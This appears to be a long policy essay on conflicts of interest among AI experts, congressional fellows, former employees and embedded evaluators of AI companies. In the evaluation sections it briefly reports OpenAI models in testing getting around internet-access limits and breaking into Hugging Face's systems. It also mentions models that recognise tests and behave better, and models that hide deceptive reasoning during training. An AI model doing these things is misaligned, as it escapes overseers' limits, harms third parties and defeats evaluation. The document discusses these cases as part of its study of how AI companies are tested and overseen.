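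The group Khanna picked may be typical of AI academics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites earlier research in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had worked for a large technology company or received money from one. If that holds for the field, a legislator who chose AI academics at random might get a similar proportion. That would make Khanna look less careless, but it would strengthen the broader argument about funders, because he would have had few experts without such ties to choose from.

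*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching measures. Casper and colleagues also checked its authors, five of whom had company roles that the article did not mention. Joelle Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Li had co-founded World Labs, Percy Liang had co-founded Together AI, Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded the software company :probabl, and Ion Stoica had co-founded both Databricks and Anyscale. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

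This finding is more useful than the count from Khanna's roundtable because the ties were specific, current and relevant to the argument. A company that builds AI may save money if legislators wait for more evidence. The omission does not show that anyone wrote the article to help a company, since the other twelve authors signed the same text and the five were open about their jobs elsewhere. Casper and colleagues also take a side in this debate, since they want governments to act sooner to gather evidence, but anyone can check the affiliations they list.

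Some of the same people opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to limit the risks they found. In August, Li (2024) argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm ...* that the bill would hurt open-source developers and university research. Neither her article nor its author note mentioned her company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time Fortune (2024) reported the bill's veto that September. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account sympathetic to the bill's supporters, pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed World Labs while campaigning against the bill, and that members of Congress had cited Li's article in opposing it. An *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill had 228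 signatories. Stoica was listed first, as a professor at Berkeley. Matei Zaharia, another Databricks co-founder, was third and also gave only his Berkeley post, although many other signatories gave company titles.

Newsom vetoed the bill and chose Li to help lead work on a replacement. The report she co-led, published in June 2025, recommended more public disclosure about safety, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It helped to shape SB 53, the AI safety law that Newsom signed that September. Her support for these measures suggests that her stake in World Labs did not determine her views, since that stake would have given her a reason to resist regulation. She had also been asking for more public support for academic AI research long before she founded the company. She should still have disclosed the company in her article, because readers in August 2024 could not have known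 what she would recommend a year later.

### Fellows and the safety funders

Congress has few technical specialists of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply the missing expertise. Some of it comes from fellows, whom an outside organisation pays to work in a congressional office for a year or so. They rarely testify, but they may brief a senator, suggest witnesses or draft questions for a hearing.

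Open Philanthropy announced in 2022 that it was supporting an initial class of 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It also gave $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a larger fellowship. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. These figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in agencies and think tanks.

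The most prominent criticism came from Politico in October 2023 and is summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Politico found that three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, as did Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings that Leach later studied. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for people with this funding to work on laws that their funder cared about.

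Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair, since Open Philanthropy had published the names and short biographies of its first fellows. But someone watching a hearing would not know that a fellow had drafted a senator's question, let alone who paid the fellow, whereas a witness can at least be asked about her funding.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices decide what its fellows work on. A person close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI. The person's anonymous account is weak evidence, but the essays are easy to check, and they suggest that Horizon does not require its fellows to agree with its main funder.

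A funder could still change the balance of advice without any such requirement. Suppose ten people advise Congress on AI full time, five worried mostly about catastrophe and five mostly about discrimination and fraud. A foundation pays for ten more advisers, eight of whom worry mostly about catastrophe. The split is now thirteen to seven. Nobody has changed her mind, and two of the new advisers disagree with the foundation's priorities, yet congressional staff hear more about catastrophe than before. This is a selection effect on the supply of experts. To find out whether it happened in Washington, someone would have to compare what the fellows advised with what their offices would otherwise have heard.

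The Washington Examiner's main example is a bill that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives, for their own reasons. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the example does not show that the fellow influenced it. Banks was already a vocal critic of China, so he may well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

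People also disagree about whose interests the safety funders serve. Lazzaro presented Open Philanthropy as part of Silicon Valley's effort to influence Congress. It does have ties to the industry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that it was an early backer of OpenAI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Some critics suspect that talk of distant catastrophe helps large AI companies by favouring rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The fight over SB 1047 counts against that theory. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, helped write the bill through its lobbying arm. OpenAI opposed the bill, despite having once been funded by Open Philanthropy itself, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic cautiously supported it after the bill's author accepted some of its suggestions, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, endorsed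 it.

AI companies have paid for congressional fellows too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed a group of AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The association selected the fellows, as Horizon does for its funders. If paying a Senate aide who works on AI with Moskovitz's money creates a conflict of interest, so does paying one with Microsoft's. The companies have a more direct financial interest, since the aide may work on a law that would cost them money, but a philanthropist may be more attached to one theory of what could go wrong.

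Companies also have other ways to reach legislators. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them, though much of the spending by Meta and Google concerned other subjects. Leading the Future, a political spending network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, campaigns against AI laws, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Removing every philanthropic fellow would make congressional staff more dependent on company briefings, so it would not leave Congress with neutral advice.

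Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers privately funded fellowships useful on the whole because they bring technical people into government, some of whom stay. But he asked Transformer why Congress should depend on outsiders for expertise when it could hire experts itself. His objection seems right, since the fellowships' defenders and critics both describe a Congress that has chosen not to pay for expertise it needs.

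### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, runs the Center for AI Safety. On 2 July 2024 he testified in favour of SB 1047 before a committee of the California legislature. Two weeks later, Gray Swan, a start-up that sold tools for testing and securing AI models, announced its public launch. Hendrycks was a co-founder and had a financial stake in the company.

Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, reported on 19 July that this could be a significant conflict of interest. The bill required outside audits of large models, so if it passed, AI companies might need more safety testing, which Gray Swan could sell them. Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had done what it said, much as an accounting firm does, and would not judge whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered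 that developers would still need test results to show an auditor, and that Gray Swan's products could supply them.

Pirate Wires had the stronger argument in that exchange, since a company can profit from a law without doing the audits itself. But it corrected its report twice. It had wrongly said that a new state agency would designate the auditors, and it changed its account of how the lobbying arm came to sponsor the bill after a staff member there said that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had approached them. Pirate Wires also had an interest of its own, because its founder, Mike Solana, worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

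On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and did not depend on the bill for its business. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain as an unpaid adviser. Some supporters later exaggerated this sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million referred to xAI shares that Hendrycks said he had turned down. Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he was taking $1 a year to advise xAI and $12 a year to advise Scale AI, a training data supplier, with no equity in either.

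Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was probably not the source of his views. He kept backing the bill until the veto, even after he no longer stood to profit from it. In 2023, before Gray Swan existed, he had also organised a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His stake was still a real conflict of interest, and he should have declared it prominently while he was campaigning for the bill.

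He was not fully independent even after giving up the shares. His organisation still relied on donors who worry about AI risk, and he still advised companies with an interest in AI policy. He was also publicly committed to the view that AI could be catastrophic, which, unlike the shares, he could not sell. A critic of safety philanthropy would say that the Gray Swan dispute concerned the least important of his ties. The grants had paid for an organisation that could help to write a state law, and it would have had much less influence without them.

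### What former employees can say

Former employees of AI companies can tell officials things that no outsider knows, such as whether a company skipped a safety test. But many of them leave with much of their wealth in company equity (shares or similar rights to part of the company's value). Equity vests over several years, after which it normally belongs to the employee, though she may have to wait for the company to let her sell it.

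In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Such an agreement goes further than an ordinary duty to protect trade secrets, because it can cover opinions based entirely on public information. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

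A hypothetical researcher leaves with $2 million in vested equity and believes that the company rushed a safety test. If a Senate committee invites her to testify, she could lose most of her savings by answering one question honestly. She may decline, and she cannot tell the committee why. The committee then hears from former employees who never signed, or who care enough about the issue to give up their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Few people with moderate concerns would do that. The terms therefore protected the company from criticism, but also made it likely that the critics who did speak would be the most alarmed.

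Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In his statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and that the papers included sweeping powers over that equity. He could have signed them without reading closely. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is little reassurance, because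 the threat could have kept former employees quiet without being enforced.

That month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and it removed those terms from its standard paperwork. Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking safety more seriously, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It said it would not enforce them and would stop using them.

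In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee held its hearing with insiders. Saunders testified that for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI employees could have got around the company's security controls and stolen its most advanced models. Senators were unlikely to get such specific information about OpenAI's practices from Altman. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

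These witnesses had interests too. Toner had lost her board seat after voting to dismiss Altman, and she worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and could gain or lose from rules about them. A senator could reasonably have asked about any of this. But the witnesses spoke less kindly of their former employers than one would expect from the usual assumption that people favour whoever made them rich.

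Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred large AI developers from using contracts or workplace rules to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem may not qualify. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common. One former OpenAI employee said the documents he signed on joining still limited what he could say, according to Neowin. Equity can discourage criticism even without a special clause, because a former employee who damages the company's reputation may reduce the value of her own shares.

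### From a tie to an influence

Most of the evidence for this view consists of ties, which show that a funder had an opportunity to influence someone, but not that the funder used it or that it worked. Anyone who used the Tech Transparency Project's list of 15 academics to predict which experts would defend technology companies would have been wrong about the AI Now Institute. Sarah Myers West was on the list because the institute, which she helps to run, had started with money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The project acknowledged that the institute later stopped taking such money and became a critic of the industry. A year after the roundtable, her co-director, Amba Kak, was the only critic of the industry among the four witnesses at the House hearing on state AI laws.

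Defenders of funded experts can point to AI Now, to Horizon's dissenting fellows and to the insiders who testified against their old employers. These cases are good evidence against the simple theory that funders buy opinions, but weaker evidence against the claim that funders influence which experts exist, because a funder can tolerate a few dissenters and still change the overall balance of views. AI Now could speak freely partly because it had found other funders, so its case does not show what happens to a research group that offends its only funder.

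Mitchell's career offers evidence both for and against this view. She and Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team, and in 2020 they worked on a paper about the harms of ever-larger language models. Google objected to the paper, and Gebru lost her job that December in the dispute. Leach says the company forced her out, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Their Google salaries had not stopped either researcher from criticising the company's products. But the team lost both its leaders, and Google's remaining researchers could have concluded that publishing such work was risky. Mitchell was able to testify to the Senate four years later because another company had hired her.

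The most useful evidence so far comes from timing. Russell warned about AI long before Musk's lawyers paid him, and Hendrycks kept supporting SB 1047 after he gave up his stake. In both cases the opinion seems to have come first and led to the money or the role, which makes it less likely that money changed what these two men believed. The larger question is how many equally capable people with other views never found a funder. Answering that would require knowing who applied for grants and fellowships, who was turned down, and whether people who published unwelcome findings lost support more often than colleagues with similar records. Funders generally publish the names of the people they support but not of those they reject.

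## The view that good testing needs closeness to the company

Professional testers often worry that the distance that protects evaluators' independence also leaves them uninformed. On this view, an expert with no client, grant or friends at an AI company may still have little to tell a legislator, because the evidence that matters is on the company's own computers.

Most outside evaluators so far have worked remotely, sending tasks to a nearly finished model over the internet, often shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses the risks that depend on how developers use AI themselves. AI companies now have models write code, run experiments and help to train other models. To judge whether that is safe, an evaluator needs to know what the models have permission to do, which of their actions the monitoring software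 covers and who reads the warnings. The argument doesn't come only from people who sell evaluations, since five of the paper's eight authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and another is Stephen Casper, who had earlier criticised AI academics for not disclosing their company ties.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a more direct interest in the argument because it now does embedded assessments. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst harm could happen before release, while only the company's staff are using the model. Much also depends on the company's procedures, which a tester can't learn about by questioning the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo's main example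 is from July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

Training raises a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model might reason openly about deceiving people halfway through its training and later stop writing such thoughts down. A tester who sees only the final version would not see this reasoning, but one with access to earlier versions could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, said after its first assessment inside Anthropic that one flaw it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure.

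Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Working on site can also be safer, because evaluators who use company laptops in company offices do not need login details that someone could steal.

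The argument is convincing for testing what happens inside a company, but weaker for testing products that outsiders can use. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or helps with fraud. Missy Cummings tested Tesla's driver assistance by driving the cars. METR also occasionally evaluates models without their developers' help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which 12 involved a partnership with the developer and three concerned Chinese models, which anyone could download.

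### Who controls each step of a commissioned test

The developer usually decides whether a test happens, which creates another selection effect. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect good news. Suppose a developer is confident about three of its models and worried about a fourth, and invites testers to examine only the first three. The testers could write three honest, favourable reports, and an official who read them would think too well of the company.

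OpenAI also chooses the testers and the topics. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack computer systems. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended and lets outside teams use their own methods, which gives them real freedom within the topics it has chosen. It sometimes vets individual testers too. Under its agreement with the nonprofit research lab Transluce, people who will work in OpenAI's offices need the company's approval, and it can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

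The company also decides what the testers can see. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They could ask for more material, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records after they found gaps in the first one. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had little recourse.

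Developers often leave testers short of time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of extremely tight deadlines that make it hard for an outsider to reach a confident conclusion. In April 2025 METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple set-ups. Too little time weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one, because a tester who finds no dangerous behaviour in a week may not have looked in the right place.

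Testers normally sign confidentiality agreements before they start, and the developer sees a draft before anyone else. Its power over the draft varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it entirely. It did neither. The reviewers, who all work for METR, made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions. Outsiders can't tell from a published review how often a company has used its veto, because a vetoed review isn't published.

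METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. The report says the companies had no right to approve it, though they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But each company could remove its own confidential information, and could leave the project silently until it had approved any such information for publication. A company that disliked METR's private findings could therefore have withdrawn without telling the public why, or even that it had taken part.

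### What evaluators accept from developers

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations or risk assessments. It does accept model access and free tokens, the units of text companies bill by, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all provided them. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so they benefit the organisation beyond the tests. But it doesn't need fees to survive. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

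Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the project, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a place to work. Other testers do take fees, but OpenAI has said that these don't depend on the test results. It has said that it offers outside testers direct payment, free use of its models, or both, on the same condition, and that some decline the payment.

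Some evaluators also have commercial interests in the industry. Apollo advertises Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents, and Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the large consulting firm Accenture. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026, sells tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Its refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day buy its evaluator still has an unusual kind of influence over it.

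Refusing fees does not end an evaluator's dependence on the developer. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with them and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim you cannot defend is good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR took no money and still adjusted its report to keep its access, which a check for payments alone would not reveal.

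### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer's role in a test is secret. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which were new and unpublished so that a model could not have learned the answers in training. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them.

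On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the benchmark's problems. Around the same time Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Until then Epoch had not told the public about the funding, and many of the mathematicians had not known about it. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

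Besides giving money, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and it could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

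Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data. The separate problem set was the more useful change because it let Epoch check a suspicious score without relying on OpenAI's word.

The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested a different version in December, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Epoch's lead mathematician had said in January that he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own tests.

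OpenAI's funding may well have made FrontierMath larger and better than Epoch could otherwise have managed, as defenders of closeness would expect. The problems came from the confidentiality clause, which kept mathematicians from choosing whether to work on OpenAI's benchmark. It also meant that readers of the December announcement could easily think OpenAI was not involved.

### The embedded arrangements of 2026

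Embedded assessment is meant to give evaluators much more information than a commissioned test usually does. How much of it they can share depends on the terms, which changed considerably during 2026.

| Arrangement | People and time | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Could redact sensitive information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Could redact any non-public information, except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
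| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, with continuing access | No veto, but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks from early December | Can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models may appear |

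METR's March pilot was a one-off engagement with only a tentative plan for a second. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had declined to act on it. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could address limitations in earlier drafts. In a separate project, which METR reported on 22 October, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

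Evaluators remain bound by these agreements when they speak to officials. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident, which METR had investigated under terms that allowed OpenAI to make redactions. Few other outsiders could have told senators as much. A senator relying on his testimony would also have good reason to ask what he had seen but could not discuss.

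In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and on 15 October the company announced that it had begun with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplied company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. Amodei had proposed letting developers remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

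Such redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work began on 12 August and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

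That reason fits within Amodei's proposal, and it may be a good one. But a rule that allows redactions for only a few reasons can still let a company remove most of the evidence, because so much of what happens inside an AI company is commercially sensitive. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

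**OpenAI's November agreements.** On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

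The four agreements differ in what they offer officials. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo plans two public reports. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and can set its own priorities within the access agreed. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, which led Mowshowitz to compare its role to contract work. Its advice could make models safer but will give a regulator less to rely on. All four organisations can publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

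Apollo accepted an unusual condition on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team ignored a warning from the monitoring software, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The engineer could be mistaken, which is a fair reason for the rule. But conversations with staff are a large part of what an evaluator gains by working in the building, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish some of what it learns from them.

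Transluce faces a more serious restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. Risks from unreleased models are one of the main reasons evaluators want to be inside the company. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should see them, but the public and most officials will not.

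Transluce secured a term under which it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Other evaluators should ask for the same term. Transluce will also set out its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Anthropic has given one organisation deeper access than OpenAI has given any of its four. The two companies differ less on publication than their announcements suggest, because either can keep important evidence out of a report. Both arrangements are voluntary. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has said that it does not claim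 to audit AI companies.

### Friends, careers and beliefs in common

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough for the job. He quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

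Few people can do this testing, and AI companies employ many of them, so an evaluator may well be examining the work of a former colleague or a future employer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to a leading AI company would be impractical and undesirable. They would manage the problem with disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods before evaluators could take jobs at the companies they had assessed.

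Those measures are better suited to jobs and friendships than to beliefs. Many people at METR, Apollo and Anthropic take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This belief could make an evaluator harsher than a neutral observer. It could also make her lenient towards a company she thinks is more careful than its rivals, if she fears bad publicity would help the rivals. And it could affect what she looks for. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could fall under the influence of the industry or of one ideology, and they see an early sign of this in the growing focus on assessors inside the leading companies. They think the field pays too little attention to everyday harms from AI products, such as those in hiring. An evaluator and a company could agree about the danger of models escaping human control while neither checks whether an employer's screening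 tool is fair. Goldman's point about experts who echo each other also implies that their agreement should reassure an official less.

The usual reply is that friendship matters less when the evaluator controls the report. Two cases offer some support for this. METR said at the top of its November report that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, a fact that friends eager to protect the company could have played down. Jurkovic and colleagues kept their conclusions after the company had read their draft. Editorial control stops a company from rewriting an unwelcome finding, but evaluators may still miss something that they and the company both take for granted.

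Charnock and colleagues suggest that people from the evaluator's organisation who do not work inside the company should periodically review the findings. This would help if an embedded evaluator had grown too fond of the company. It would help less with beliefs that the whole organisation shares, so some reviewers should come from elsewhere, ideally including people who doubt that catastrophe is the main risk. These outside reviewers would also need to see the evidence, so the redactions matter more than they would if everyone already trusted the evaluator.

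The chair of a UK House of Commons committee, Liam Byrne, has now asked for that evidence by requesting the full version of METR's November report. Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the redacted material could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He is right, provided the committee can keep the material secure and find someone without close ties to METR to help interpret it. He asked for the report by 11 December.

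## Does being hired by one side change an expert's conclusions?

Selection and allegiance can produce the same one-sided testimony, but they call for different remedies. Hiding the client's identity from the expert could prevent allegiance, because she would not know which side to favour. It would do little about selection, since a lawyer could still commission ten reports and show the court only the most helpful one. Making lawyers disclose every expert they consulted would expose selection, but it wouldn't show whether working for them had biased the expert they chose.

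### How much selection can do by itself

Suppose a lawsuit depends on the probability that a better safeguard would have prevented an injury, and that experts' honest estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average estimate is 0.5. The plaintiff's lawyer interviews nine experts and hires the one with the highest estimate, while the developer's lawyer interviews nine others and hires the one with the lowest. On average, the court hears estimates of about 0.9 and 0.1.

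The estimates of *n* randomly chosen experts, marked on a line from 0 to 1, divide it into *n* + 1 stretches, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The lowest estimate is one stretch above 0, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). The highest is one stretch below 1, so it averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The difference between those averages, (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), grows with the number of experts interviewed.

| Experts each side interviews | Developer's expert, on average | Plaintiff's expert, on average | Difference |
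|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The first few interviews matter most. Going from one interview to four opens a gap of 0.6, while going from nine to nineteen adds only 0.1.

A judge who averaged the two sides' opinions would get the right answer, 0.5, in each of these cases, but only because both sides searched equally hard and expert opinion was evenly spread. If the developer interviewed 19 experts and the injured user could afford to interview three, the court would hear opinions of about 0.05 and 0.75, and the average would fall to 0.4. Averaging also fails when most experts lean one way, because a long enough search will still find a witness at each end.

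The size of the effect also depends on how much experts disagree. If their honest estimates ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6 and each side interviewed nine experts, the two sides would hire witnesses with estimates of about 0.42 and 0.58, and the choice of expert would hardly matter.

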